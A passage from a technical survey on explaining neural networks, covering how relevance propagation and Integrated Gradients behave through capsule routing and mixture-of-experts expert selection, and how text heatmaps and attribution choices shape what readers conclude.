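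One can write out the routing passes as successive layers and propagate relevance through all of them. With two passes, each prediction for A enters the calculation three times, once in each sum and once in the agreement between them, and with three passes it enters five times. Each pass adds products and a softmax, so the choices discussed for attention have to be made again at every pass.

| Scores for A, length 0.61 after two passes | Each lower capsule | Sum |
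|---|---|---|
| Epsilon rule, couplings fixed | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| Gradient times input, couplings fixed | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Gradient times input, through the loop | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| AttnLRP's rules, through the loop | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Removal, couplings fixed | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Removal, routing run again | 0.41 | 0.82 |

Removing a capsule causes a larger loss when routing runs again, because each capsule also strengthens the other's coupling to A. Gradient times input reflects this by rising from 0.24 to 0.33, though it's a coincidence that 0.33 equals the loss with fixed couplings. AttnLRP's rules lower the score because they send half of each product's relevance to the coupling, and the softmax's hidden bias absorbs most of that half. Including the routing loop therefore doesn't guarantee that a score will reflect the loop's effect.

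With more passes, the gradient doesn't capture the effect either. After ten passes the couplings to A are about 0.998, where the softmax hardly responds to small changes, so the loop adds almost nothing to the gradient. But removing one capsule and rerunning the routing still returns the other's coupling to 0.50. A then falls from 0.80 to 0.20, whereas with fixed couplings it would fall only to 0.50. *Adaptive Routing Between Capsules* (2019) reports a related problem in training, where sparse couplings make most of the gradient between capsule layers very small.

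### Does learned routing carry meaning?

Propagating relevance through the routing loop is worthwhile only if routing affects the output, and Sabour and colleagues found some evidence that it does. A single pass leaves all couplings uniform. Using three passes instead of one reduced the error on overlapping digits from 7.5% to 5.2%. On single digits, it reduced the error from 0.29% to 0.25% when training included a reconstruction task, but brought no improvement without that task.

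Paik, Kwak and Kim (2019), in *Capsule Networks Need an Improved Routing Algorithm*, compared five routing algorithms against two alternatives, uniform couplings and random couplings. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the algorithm of Sabour and colleagues reached 88.4% accuracy with three passes and 86.5% with ten. Uniform couplings reached 90.9% and random ones 91.1%. Only one of the five algorithms did better than both alternatives, and its margin was smaller than the variation between runs.

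They also trained networks with routing and switched to uniform couplings for testing. On photographs of toys from many angles, the original algorithm's accuracy was 91.1% with routing and 91.4% with uniform couplings. This bears directly on the relevance-path claim, because if replacing the couplings leaves accuracy intact, their values can't be the main reason for most of the correct classifications.

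Paik and colleagues then compared two ways of classifying digits, by the parents' lengths before routing and by the total coupling each parent received. Both methods were correct on 95.75% of images, and exactly one was correct on 1.75%. Paik and colleagues conclude that routing rarely changes the class. The comparison is indirect, since neither method uses the network's final output, but it fits the other results.

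Repeating the loop also pushes the couplings towards 0 or 1. A stronger coupling pulls the parent's output towards the capsule's prediction, which increases agreement and strengthens the coupling again. After ten passes, most couplings in the networks tested were close to 0 and a few were close to 1. In the two-capsule example, the coupling to A is 0.62 in the second pass, 0.75 in the third and 0.998 in the tenth, although the predictions never change. A sharp relevance path may therefore reflect the number of passes more than the strength of the evidence.

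In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (2023), Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues tested whether couplings form a parse tree, a hierarchy in which each active capsule represents a part and each strong coupling assigns it to a whole. They trained 121 architectures on digits and CIFAR-10. To measure how much routing depended on the image, they recorded how much each coupling varied between images and converted this variation into an effective number of parents per capsule.

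In a digit network with four routing layers, this number was 4.5 in the first layer, 1.7 and 1.8 in the middle two, and 3.8 in the last. Routing in the middle layers was therefore almost static, so a map of those couplings would mostly describe the trained network rather than its response to a particular image. The result applies less clearly to the last layer, or to the original network, which has only one routing layer. The models also learned their starting logits, which are the same for every image and could have made routing more static.

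The capsules did not behave like parts either. All first-layer capsules were active on every image, so their activity could not indicate that a part was present. In the fourth layer, 63% were dead, meaning they stayed close to zero on all images. The activity of the intermediate capsules also changed when the digits were rotated or otherwise distorted, although a part should remain present when it is rotated. Models with uniform couplings again classified better.

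Other studies reach similar conclusions about the benefits once credited to routing. *Improving the Robustness of Capsule Networks to Image Affine Transformations* (2019) finds that removing routing does not reduce generalisation or robustness to affine transformations, and *RobCaps* (2023) finds little difference in a deeper capsule network. *Examining the Benefits of Capsule Neural Networks* (Punjabi, Schmid and Katsaggelos, 2020) reports an error of 0.34% on digits for a capsule network without routing or reconstruction, against 0.49% for an ordinary convolutional network. The overlapping digits remain the best case for routing, and none of these results shows that it is unimportant there.

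### Later attribution methods for capsules

Gu and Tresp (2020), in *Interpretable Graph Capsule Networks for Object Recognition*, argue that the routing loop makes LRP hard to apply to capsules, whereas gradients and Integrated Gradients carry over easily. They replaced routing with an attention layer whose weights sum to 1 over the lower capsules for each class. This is the normalisation that Shahroudnejad and colleagues had attributed to ordinary capsule networks. It also lets a capsule on the background have almost no weight for any class, which routing doesn't allow because each capsule's couplings must sum to 1 over its parents.

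In a deletion test that replaced small patches with random values, the attention maps did better than gradients and Integrated Gradients. On pictures of clothing, Integrated Gradients did worse than replacing patches in random order. Gu and Tresp ran the test only on their own model, so it provides little evidence about explanations of networks that still use routing.

Two works still use couplings. *Hierarchical Object-Centric Learning with Capsule Networks* (2024) multiplies each coupling to the predicted class by the lower capsule's activity. This removes inactive capsules from the map, but an active capsule that opposes the class still gets a positive score. *Capsule Networks Do Not Need to Model Everything* (2022) rounds the final couplings to a few levels, counts how often each pattern occurs within a class, and uses the entropy of these counts to measure how simple the parse tree is.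 Low entropy makes the trees easier to list, but in the extreme case every image of a class has the same tree, so the tree can't explain what was particular to any one image.

Mohammadi and Plataniotis, who co-authored the relevance-path claim, later used a backward pass themselves in *HistoSegCap* (Mansoori, Shahabodini and colleagues, 2024). *HistoSegCap* states that no existing interpretation method was designed specifically for capsules. To locate tissue types in microscope images, the team averaged the gradients of the class score over 40 noisy copies of each image, multiplied the resulting map by a reconstruction of the tissue, and masked the background.

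The overlap with hand-drawn regions was 0.567 for functional tissue types, slightly above the 0.562 achieved by the best of six other methods. This result may not be due to the gradients, since it also depends on the reconstruction and the mask. Mansoori and colleagues used the same 43 hand-segmented patches to tune the method and to measure its performance.

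## What does relevance mean when a model chooses which experts to run?

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model cuts connections, unlike a capsule network, where every coupling stays above zero and routing only weakens connections. The experts are feed-forward networks, and the router in each MoE layer selects only a few of them to run for each token. The model can therefore have far more parameters than it uses on any one token. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) describes Mixtral 8x7B, a language model whose router selects two of eight experts.

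### Scores, selection and gate weights

The router multiplies the token's vector x by a learned matrix, which gives each expert a score. It keeps the k experts with the highest scores (top-k selection) and uses a softmax to turn scores into positive gate weights. The layer's output is the weighted sum of what the selected experts produce:

y = Σ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x), summed over the selected experts

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ(x) is its gate weight. Some models apply the softmax only to the selected experts, and others apply it to all experts. Either way, an unselected expert has a gate weight of zero (*The Expert Strikes Back*, 2026).

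Suppose a router gives three experts scores of 2, 1 and 0.9 and selects the top two. A softmax over those two scores gives gate weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If the selected experts produce 4 and 1 in some entry of the output vector, the layer outputs 0.73 · 4 + 0.27 · 1 = 3.19 there. The third expert would have produced 10 there, but it doesn't run.

The input affects this output through the gate weights, which change smoothly with the scores, and through the selection of experts, which changes abruptly. Raising the third score from 0.9 to 0.99 has no effect. Once it passes 1, the third expert replaces the second and the output jumps from 3.19 to 5.61. The two experts' scores are equal at that point, so the third gets the same gate weight the second had, and the jump is this weight times the difference between their outputs, 0.27 · 9. Switching between two experts with nearly the same output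 therefore barely changes the result.

Existing propagation rules can handle the smooth part, where a gate weight multiplies an expert's output. A rule can split the product's relevance equally between the two or give it all to the expert. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) confirms on two Granite models that the residual connection adds an MoE layer's output to the token's vector, as it does an ordinary layer's. Inside the layer, however, comparing the relevance of individual neurons across inputs can fail, because two inputs may go to different experts, which have no neurons in common. For example, the scores for a sentence with and without "not" may belong to neurons in different experts.

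The selection has no propagation rule of its own. Like a quantiser's codebook lookup, it has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, and an unselected expert gets no relevance for its output, however narrowly it missed selection. If the softmax covers all three experts, the third score receives relevance through the shared denominator, but that relevance can be misleading. In the example, the gate weights would be 0.59 and 0.22, the output would be 2.57, and AttnLRP's rules would give the third score a relevance of −0.23. The sign is correct for small changes, because raising the third score to just below 1 reduces the other two weights and lowers the output to 2.52. Just above 1, the third expert replaces the second and the output jumps to 4.42.

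Removing an expert can also mean different things. With a softmax over the selected experts and fixed gate weights, the second expert has a relevance of 0.27. Setting its output to zero lowers the layer's output by 0.27, which matches its relevance. Giving its weight to the first expert raises the layer's output by 0.81, and letting the router select the third expert instead raises it by 2.31.

### A function with a switch

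A function of one variable shows how a jump affects an attribution. Let f(x) = x below 0.5 and f(x) = 3x from 0.5 on. At x = 1 the output is 3. On the path from 0 to 1, the slope is 1 for the first half and 3 for the second, so Integrated Gradients assigns x the average, 2. The missing 1 is the jump at 0.5, where the output goes from 0.5 to 1.5. The gradients on either side don't include this jump, so using more steps along the path doesn't help. Completeness holds only for functions that are smooth enough along the path.

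LRP assigns the full output of 3 to x, because the part of the function that ran was 3x. Relevance is conserved, but LRP would give the same score if the function were 3x everywhere, so the score contains no information about the switch. The score happens to equal the drop in output when x is set to zero. Lowering x only to 0.4 reduces the output by 2.6, whereas the formula 3x predicts 1.8 because it leaves out the switch.

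With a single input, all the relevance goes to that input. In a version with a second input r that controls the switch, the output is x if r is below 0.5 and 3x otherwise. Here r chooses the branch, as a router would, and x supplies the value that the branch multiplies.

| Scores at x = 1, r = 1, output 3 | Signal x | Switch r | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP on the branch that ran | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 2 | 0 | 2 |
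| Integrated Gradients, jump credited to r | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Shapley values, zero baseline | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Leave-one-out, removed input set to zero | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Setting r to zero lowers the output from 3 to 1, yet LRP and ordinary Integrated Gradients both assign r a score of zero. Only Integrated Gradients reveals the omission, because its scores don't sum to the total they should, while LRP's do.

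The third row follows a method developed for credit scoring in *Generalized Integrated Gradients* (Merrill, Ward and colleagues, 2019). Lenders often combine neural networks with decision trees, whose output changes only in jumps at thresholds. The method adds up the gradients between jumps, then adds the jumps. When a single input crosses a threshold, the method attributes the whole jump to that input.

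This method works less well for a router. *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (2020) describes it as covering boundaries at right angles to the input axes, such as "income above 30,000". The boundary between two experts lies where their scores are equal. Each score depends on every entry of the token's vector and, through attention, on other words. Several words usually act together to move a token across the boundary, so an attribution has to divide the jump among them, which is the same problem of joint effects.

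Fixing the branch also restores completeness. If the function uses 3x along the whole path, Integrated Gradients gives x a score of 3 and r a score of 0. These scores sum to the change in output, but they explain a function that has no switch.

### The 2024 results on Mixtral

Achtibat and colleagues ran the first prominent test of LRP on an MoE language model in 2024, applying AttnLRP to Mixtral 8x7B. They used SQuAD v2, a set of questions about short texts in which human annotators have marked the answer. For each question that the model answered correctly, they computed relevance for the answer's tokens and checked whether the highest-scoring token in the prompt was inside the marked passage. It was in 96% of cases with AttnLRP, 68% with Integrated Gradients, 56% with gradient times input, 50% with CP-LRP and 3% with a random choice.

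Achtibat and colleagues attribute the gap to Mixtral's expert layers, with their additional softmax, and to its gated feed-forward layers. The much smaller gap on Flan-T5-XL, which has no experts, fits this explanation, but as on LLaMA 2, the comparison also changes the treatment of attention. CP-LRP may also have failed because it put a great deal of relevance on the marker at the start of the text, as it did in an example on LLaMA 2. If it did so on Mixtral, it would often have failed this test even if it ranked the other tokens well.

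AttnLRP's lead also depends on the measure. When Achtibat and colleagues compared all positively scored tokens with the marked answer, AttnLRP's overlap was 0.72. The overlap was 0.83 for AtMan, which suppresses attention to one token at a time and records the effect. However, AtMan's top token was in the answer 86% of the time, less often than AttnLRP's.

The results support AttnLRP's rules for the smooth parts of the model. They don't test expert selection, because both LRP variants treat the selected experts as fixed and the test never changes the input. A token in the answer would probably be relevant under any sensible account of how the model copies text. But the words that led the router to choose an expert could be elsewhere in the prompt, and the test would count a high relevance score on them as an error. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that the model need not rely only on the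 marked passage. They also stored Mixtral's weights as 4-bit numbers, and they leave open how such compression affects relevance.

### Integrated Gradients with and without a fixed selection

*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) measures how much of the output Integrated Gradients misses in OLMoE-1B-7B, an open MoE model. The model answered questions from a public collection, and Integrated Gradients attributed the logit of each generated token along a path from all-zero word vectors to the real ones. The scores should add up to the change in output along this path. The completeness residual is the gap between their sum and that change, as a percentage of the change. The step function above has a residual of 33%.

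Nguyen compared two settings on 60 questions: the router either selected experts again at each step along the path or reused its selection for the real input. The gate weights could still vary when the selection was reused. With a new selection at every step, the median residual was 56% at 20 steps, 121% at 50 and 47% at 200. With the selection fixed, it fell from 37% at 50 steps to 17% at 200. The fixed selection gave a smaller residual on all 60 questions at 50 steps and on 57 at 200.

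This is strong evidence that changes of expert cause much of the missing total, because the two settings differ in nothing else. However, the 47% must also include numerical error, so it does not measure the jumps alone. If missed jumps were the only problem, the residual would settle at their net size as the number of steps grew, as it settles at 33% for the step function. Instead, the median rises to 121% and then falls to 47%, so it has not settled. The fixed version still misses 17%, which may be partly because normalisation makes the output change very steeply near a baseline of zeros.

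Nguyen ruled out a basic programming error by checking that the code gives exact scores on a linear model. In pilot runs on Mixtral and Qwen1.5-MoE, the residual was also large and irregular when experts were selected anew. Holding the selection fixed changed the residual substantially, but it did not come close to zero. On Steerling-8B, a model that generates text by filling in masked words and has no expert selection on the path, the residual fell from 97% at one step to 18% at 256 steps. Steerling-8B also differs from OLMoE in size, design and training data, so comparing the two adds little to the comparison within OLMoE.

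Reusing the selection means that, at the start of the path, the model processes empty word vectors with experts that the router chose for real words. The scores therefore explain a network that always runs these experts. This network matches the actual model only for inputs that lead to the same selection. As with the function 3x, completeness improves partly because the scores explain something simpler than the actual model.

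Token rankings could still be useful when the residual was large. In a deletion test on OLMoE, removing tokens in the order given by Integrated Gradients did more damage than removing them in random order for 91% of the generated tokens. In the insertion test, which restores tokens, the ranking beat random order for 78%. The size of the residual was only weakly correlated with how well a ranking did (−0.26 for deletion and −0.22 for insertion). Nguyen concludes that completeness is a poor guide to whether a ranking is useful.

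The switch example shows how both results can hold. Integrated Gradients gives x a score of 2 and r a score of 0. These scores miss a third of the output but rank the two inputs correctly, since removing x lowers the output more. But if a third input u adds 0.1 to the output, it gets a score of 0.1 and ranks above r, although removing r lowers the output by 2. A ranking with such an error can still easily beat a random one, so the 91% doesn't show that Integrated Gradients finds the words that determine the routing.

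### Predicting the effect of replacing an expert

A more direct way to study routing is to force the model to select different experts and measure the effect. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma4-26B-A4B, which select eight experts per layer from 256 and 128 respectively. They gave both models the same 158 multiple-choice questions. At the last position of the prompt, they replaced one selected expert in each of one, two or three chosen layers and let the model continue. They measured the effect as the change in the difference between the logits of the reference answer and its strongest competitor.

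They then tried to predict these effects from derivatives. Their main baseline moves gradually from the original expert's output to the replacement's, takes first and second derivatives at five points along the way, and adds up the predicted changes. The router selects experts again at each point, so the baseline accounts for the fact that later layers may use other experts and misses only the jumps between them.

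Xu and colleagues ran the models twice on 24 of the questions, with 32 combinations of replacements per question. Later layers selected their experts freely in one run and kept their original experts in the other, where the gate weights could still change.

| Replacing experts in two or three layers (logit units) | Qwen3.6 | Gemma4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of the effect, later experts free | 0.1078 | 0.4007 |
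| Average size of the effect, later experts fixed | 0.0983 | 0.3718 |
| Prediction error with five samples, later experts free | 0.0553 | 0.1215 |
| Prediction error with five samples, later experts fixed | 0.0002 | 0.0014 |

With later experts fixed, the derivatives predict the effect almost perfectly, even though its average size is still over 90% of what it was. Fixing the experts also changes the effect being predicted, so Xu and colleagues warn against reading the fall in error as the share of the effect that routing causes. But they also found that the effects in the two runs differed on average by 0.058 for Qwen3.6 and 0.123 for Gemma4, about the same as the baseline's errors. The baseline therefore seems to capture nearly everything except the changes of expert.

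The averages are similar, but individual cases differ widely. For Qwen3.6, the gap of 0.058 between free and fixed routing is more than half the average effect. A method that perfectly predicted the effects under fixed routing would still be far off for many replacements when routing is free. At least one later layer changed its experts in 91.5% of the combinations on Qwen3.6 and 83.5% on Gemma4. These figures come from replacing experts at a single position. Removing a word changes the computation at many positions, so it could well cause more switches, but the experiment doesn't test that.

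Taking more derivatives hardly helped. On eight combinations per question, going from five samples to twenty left the error at 0.0569 on Qwen3.6 and lowered it from 0.1152 to 0.1134 on Gemma4. Xu and colleagues explain this with a short proof. If a function F is smooth along a path except at a few jumps, then

F(end) − F(start) = integral of the slope + sum of the jumps

and adding samples only improves the estimate of the integral. For the function f above, this reads 3 = 2 + 1. Their formula gives 1.8 with five samples and 2 with twenty, and no number of samples brings it to 3.

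Their correction estimates what the derivatives miss. It first runs the unmodified model once and records the router scores and the outputs of candidate experts, including some that the router did not select. It also records derivatives that describe how each expert's output affects later router scores and the final answer. For a given replacement, it goes through the later layers in order, predicts the new router scores and applies the model's own selection rule. If the rule brings in a different expert, the correction uses that expert's recorded output to estimate the effect on the layers that follow. It makes this calculation once with free selection and once with the original experts. The difference estimates the effect of the switches, and the method adds it to an ordinary prediction from the first and second derivatives at the starting point:

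predicted effect = derivative prediction + (estimate with free selection − estimate with fixed experts)

The function with inputs x and r shows when this works. Suppose x stays at 1 and r goes from 0 to 1. The derivative with respect to r is zero, so the first term predicts no change. The recorded outputs of the two branches at x = 1 are 1 and 3, so the correction adds 2, the exact change. If both inputs go from 0 to 1, the recorded outputs are both 0, so the correction adds nothing and the prediction is 1 instead of 3. Xu and colleagues note that their estimates may be less accurate for large interventions.

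On all 158 questions, the correction reduced the average error by 60–63% on Qwen3.6 and by 22–47% on Gemma4, depending on the question set. On the 24 questions above, the errors were 0.0304 and 0.0717, so the correction removed less than half of the baseline's error. It also helped to find the most influential replacements. On Qwen3.6, it found 79% of the five combinations with the largest true effects, against 63% for the baseline. On Gemma4, the share rose from 78% to 83%, a gain about as large as its standard error.

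These gains come from calculations with 32-bit numbers. Earlier measurements on one question set used bfloat16, the 16-bit format in which both Nguyen and Achtibat and colleagues ran their models. In those measurements, the correction reduced the error by only about 6% on Qwen3.6 and 14% on Gemma4. The evidence that jumps cause the error is much stronger than the evidence that the correction would help in practice.

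The other obstacle is computing time. For 32 combinations on one Qwen3.6 question, preparing the recorded quantities took 67 seconds and computing the derivatives took another 44, while running the model with all 32 replacements took 2.3 seconds. The preparation can be reused for further replacements on the same prompt, but the derivatives alone take about 19 times as long as the runs they are meant to predict, and about five times as long on Gemma4. In the current implementation, measuring the effects directly is faster and gives exact results.

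### Explaining the selection itself

All these methods measure how the selection affects the output, but they don't explain why a token went to a particular expert. *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) looked for the reason in the attention layers. Suppressing a single attention head in a Qwen model lowered the average gate probability of the top four experts by 54% and the model's mean reciprocal rank, a measure of how high the correct answer ranks among its predictions, by 29%. Forcing one expert to run regardless of its score brought the mean reciprocal rank to 85% of its original value. If the head was still suppressed during this test, forcing the expert recovered about half of the loss. The rest of the loss could come from other experts or from missing information that the head normally supplies directly.

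*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) describes in words when each expert runs. It starts from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a token's vector as a combination of a few features out of tens of thousands. Many of these features correspond to recognisable topics or kinds of phrase. For each expert, RouterInterp selects the 45 features whose removal would most affect whether the router chooses that expert, as estimated with gradients. It then collects passages where a feature is active and the token went to the expert, and passages where the same feature is active but the token went elsewhere. A language model writes a description from these contrasting examples.

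To test a description, Lasy and colleagues asked a second language model to use it to predict whether highlighted tokens in new passages had gone to the expert. They scored the predictions with F1, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases found. RouterInterp scored 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 on OLMoE. A list of each expert's most frequent tokens scored 0.30 and 0.34, and answering "yes" every time would score 0.26. The descriptions are therefore informative, but on gpt-oss-20b more than half of the positive predictions were wrong. Predicting that model's routing directly from the features scored 0.73, so putting them into words loses a good deal of information.

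The descriptions also show why relevance for a whole expert is hard to interpret. Lasy and colleagues sorted the features into about 50 groups by topic and looked at the 20 most predictive features of each expert. In both models, these 20 fell into 11 groups on average, compared with one group for an expert with a single speciality and about 17 under random assignment. One expert responded both to preprocessor directives in C and C++ code and to spices and herbs. A reader could not work out which of these roles the expert played in a given sentence from a high relevance score, or from the descriptions, which summarise an expert's behaviour over many texts.

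For a single token, relevance propagation can start at the router instead of the output. As with two attention logits, it would explain a difference, here between the scores of the lowest-scoring expert selected and the highest-scoring one rejected. In the three-expert example, this is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Router scores are linear in the router's input vector, so the epsilon rule can divide the difference among that vector's entries without passing through a softmax or top-k step. Propagating relevance further back to the words still requires choosing rules for attention and normalisation. The result would show which words led to one expert being selected over the other, including words like the switch r that receive no relevance when propagation starts at the output.

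The difficulty is the number of selections. OLMoE has 16 layers, so a prompt of 100 tokens involves 1,600 selections. A narrow margin between two experts doesn't make a selection important, since both may produce nearly the same output. Finding the selections that matter requires measuring how switching experts in each one would change the final answer. The method that currently takes the least compute is to force the switch and run the model again.

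## What does a highlighted word tell the reader?

People usually see a method's scores for text as a heatmap, whichever rules the method uses for attention, normalisation and experts. A heatmap is the text with some words coloured, often red for words that support the output and blue for words that oppose it. Software has to reduce thousands of numbers to one colour per word, and several of the steps discard information. Even an accurate colour applies to a single word, which may have affected the output only in combination with others.

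### From relevance to colour

LRP gives a separate relevance to each of the hundreds or thousands of entries in a token's vector. The software usually adds these up to get one score per token. This preserves the total relevance, but opposite contributions cancel. A token whose entries have relevances of 5 and −5 gets a score of zero, the same as a token that had no influence. In a linear model, removing the first token would indeed leave the output unchanged, but its score doesn't show that its entries pushed the output in opposite directions.

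Other methods ignore the signs and add up the sizes. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, use one score of each kind. If g is the gradient of the output with respect to a token's vector x, the scores are

gradient norm: S = Σₖ |gₖ|
gradient times input: S = Σₖ gₖxₖ

Positive and negative terms don't cancel in the gradient norm, but the norm is never negative, so it can't distinguish words that support the output from words that oppose it.

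Signs are hard to interpret even if a method keeps them. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* tested them on sentences where a model had to choose between a singular and a plural verb. The test was based on the assumption that the verb's subject should have positive relevance and all other tokens zero or negative relevance. Random signs agreed with this assumption 50% of the time, and two LRP variants only 23–45%, depending on the model. The paper concludes that the assumption is wrong. When scores must add up to a positive total, many words can easily end up with small positive scores, so a faint red highlight doesn't show that a word was part of the evidence a person would look for.

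The next step merges tokens into words. If a model splits "unhelpful" into "un", "help" and "ful", with scores of −3, 1 and 0.5, the word's sum is −1.5 and its average is −0.5. A reader can't tell from either number that the prefix opposed the output while the rest supported it. The choice between sum and average matters more for longer units. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages token scores over whole sentences. Suppose a 20-token sentence has one token that scores 10 and 19 that score 0, while a two-token sentence has two tokens that score 1 each. The longer sentence scores higher by sum (10 to 2), but the shorter one scores higher by average (1 to 0.5).

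The best unit also depends on the method. *Tokengeist* (2026), which traces the influence of earlier parts of a conversation on later ones, compared words with sentences on 20 conversations. Methods based on average attention did better with sentences, probably because attention tends to concentrate on punctuation and special tokens, and averaging over a sentence dilutes this effect. Another method, AttnTrace, did better with words, and its recall of the true sources was 0.28 higher than with sentences on one of the two sets of conversations.

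Finally, the software scales the scores to fit the colour range. If it scales each sentence separately, the highest-scoring word is always bright red, whether it contributed 0.01 or 10. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, avoided this problem by dividing all their scores by 0.405, the largest score in their data, so that the strongest colour stood for the same score in every sentence. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) marks the top 10% of tokens and leaves the others plain, which makes methods easy to compare but hides how much the scores differ.

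### "Not bad"

When an image classifier relies on a copyright tag, a viewer can recognise the tag and judge it separately from the rest of the picture. Words more often change the effect of other words. Pixels interact too, as the blank top of the handwritten 4 showed, but a single short word can reverse the meaning of another.

Suppose a sentiment model gives "bad" alone a score of −2 and "not" alone a score of 0. Their interaction adds 3, so "not bad" scores 0 − 2 + 3 = +1. The interaction belongs to both words, like the joint effect of two multiplied signals, but a heatmap has to assign it to one word or split it between them.

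| Scores for "not bad", output +1 | "not" | "bad" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction divided equally | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Interaction given to "not" | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Interaction given to "bad" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out | 3 | 1 | 4 |

All three divisions conserve the total. The score of −2 is what "bad" contributes without "not", and +1 is what it adds when "not" is present. Their average, −0.5, is the Shapley value. The division an LRP rule produces depends on how the network computes the interaction.

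The first two heatmaps would both look sensible, with a red "not" and a blue "bad". But "bad" raises this phrase's score, since deleting it lowers the score from 1 to 0, so a reader who took the blue to mean the opposite would be mistaken. Without "not", "bad" would lower the score, and no colour on a single word can show that its effect depends on another word.

*Faithfulness Evaluation* describes a real, long film review that a model classified as negative. The decisive phrase was "very little positive". The Grad-ELLM method highlighted the phrase, whereas other methods tended to mark "positive" or nearby tokens. A reader who saw only "positive" highlighted would probably think the model had misread the review. This is a single selected example, so it doesn't show how often each method fails. Even if all three words are highlighted, the reader has to infer from knowing English that "little"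 reverses "positive". The highlighting would be the same if the model had treated the words as separate evidence.

Scores for pairs of words can show some of the interactions between them. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) applied AttnLRP to the language model Gemma 3, and the method ranked "recipe", "vegan" and "butter" as the most influential words in a prompt. Adding interaction scores brought out the pairs "is–vegan" and "honey–butter" in that prompt, and "chest–ct" and "class–ify" in another. The tokeniser had split the single word "classify", so some strong interactions reflect tokenisation rather than how the model relates words.

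### What a map of generated text explains

A classifier produces one output from a fixed input. A language model generates its answer one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. A request to explain "the output" can therefore refer to several different calculations. To make the choice explicit, Nguyen proposes that every explanation should state an attribution contract with five elements:

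- the score, such as the logit or the probability of a token;
- what the method holds fixed;
- the output to be explained, which may be a token or a whole passage;
- the process that generates the text, for example token by token;
- the features that are eligible to receive attribution.

A word held fixed stays in the model's input but gets no attribution. With Integrated Gradients, for example, the word keeps its real vector along the whole path from the baseline.

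Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The contract determines what a map for "noir" will show.

| Question | Held fixed | Eligible words |
|---|---|---|
| What helped the model predict "noir" at this step? | Nothing | The prompt and "Le chien est" |
| Which words of the prompt account for "noir"? | "Le chien est" | The prompt |
| Which words of the prompt account for the whole sentence? | "Le chien est noir" | The prompt |

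In Nguyen's example, most of the attribution under the first contract goes to "Le chien est", because those words make an adjective likely. Under the second, it goes mainly to "black". Both maps can be correct, but the second leaves out any influence the prompt had on "noir" through the earlier French words. The third adds up the log-probabilities of all the generated tokens, so it also includes the prompt's direct effect on "chien" and the other generated tokens.

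The process matters because some models don't write from left to right. A model that fills in masked words may settle on the answer "Paris" at any of several stages. One can then score the words of the prompt to ask which of them led to "Paris", or score the stages to ask when the model settled on it.

Nguyen measured the effect of these choices on OLMoE, using 120 factual questions and answers of up to 16 tokens. The study used Integrated Gradients to attribute each generated token to the prompt and the earlier output. Ignoring signs, an average of 29% of the attribution went to the model's own earlier tokens, 25% to the question, 10% to the system prompt (the general instructions that precede the question), and 36% to template tokens, which mark where each part of a conversation begins and ends. The shares could differ for long answers, which have many more earlier tokens.

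Nguyen then held the earlier output fixed and ranked the words of the prompt again. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.63 with the old one, where 1 would mean the same order. The two top-five lists overlapped by 56% on average. So removing the model's own words from the map doesn't by itself turn an explanation of the next token into an explanation of how the prompt affected it.

Suppose a model summarises a report and states a fact that isn't in it. A map of the false word shows most of the attribution on the summary's preceding words and little on the report. The map only shows which words helped predict the next one, and the preceding words of a sentence nearly always do. Concluding from it that the report played no part in the error is an example of what Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. To find out whether a passage in the report contributed to the error, a developer has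 to hold the summary's earlier words fixed and attribute the false word to the report alone. The answer affects the remedy, which could be to change how the model generates text or to correct the source document.

### Logit, log-probability or probability

Even for the same token and eligible words, the map depends on which number it explains. Nguyen compared rankings of the prompt's tokens for the generated token's logit, log-probability and probability.

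| Scores compared | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The logit z of a token w measures the model's support for w without comparing it with other tokens. The log-probability subtracts a term that depends on all the candidates:

log p(w) = z(w) − log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

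Suppose a word in the prompt raises the logit of every possible next token by 2. This adds 2 to the logit of any given token w but doesn't change w's log-probability, which depends only on the differences between logits. A relevance map for w's logit can therefore highlight a word that had no effect on the model's prediction.

The low correlation between the attributions for probability and log-probability is more surprising, since the two scores always rise together. The gradient of the probability is p(w) times the gradient of the log-probability. At a single point, p(w) is the same for every input word, so gradient times input would rank the words identically for both scores. But Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path on which p(w) changes. The probability version gives little weight to the parts of the path where the token is unlikely, which the log-probability version includes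 in full. Some of the disagreement may also be numerical error, since Integrated Gradients left much of the output unaccounted for on OLMoE when the router could switch experts.

### Attention sinks

Much of the 36% on template tokens went to the marker at the start of the text. Attention weights sum to one, so a head must put weight somewhere even when no token is useful, and it often goes to a token with little content. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

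Sinks affect several kinds of explanation, not only those that pass relevance backwards. *A Close Look* found that, in example heatmaps for Llama-3.2-1B, ALTI-Logit, a method that treats attention weights as constants, gave high relevance to both the start marker and the verb's subject. AttnLRP's maps were more concentrated on the subject. *SPES* (2024), which explains speech-to-text models by perturbing their inputs, also reports high scores on the start marker, as well as on the most recently generated token.

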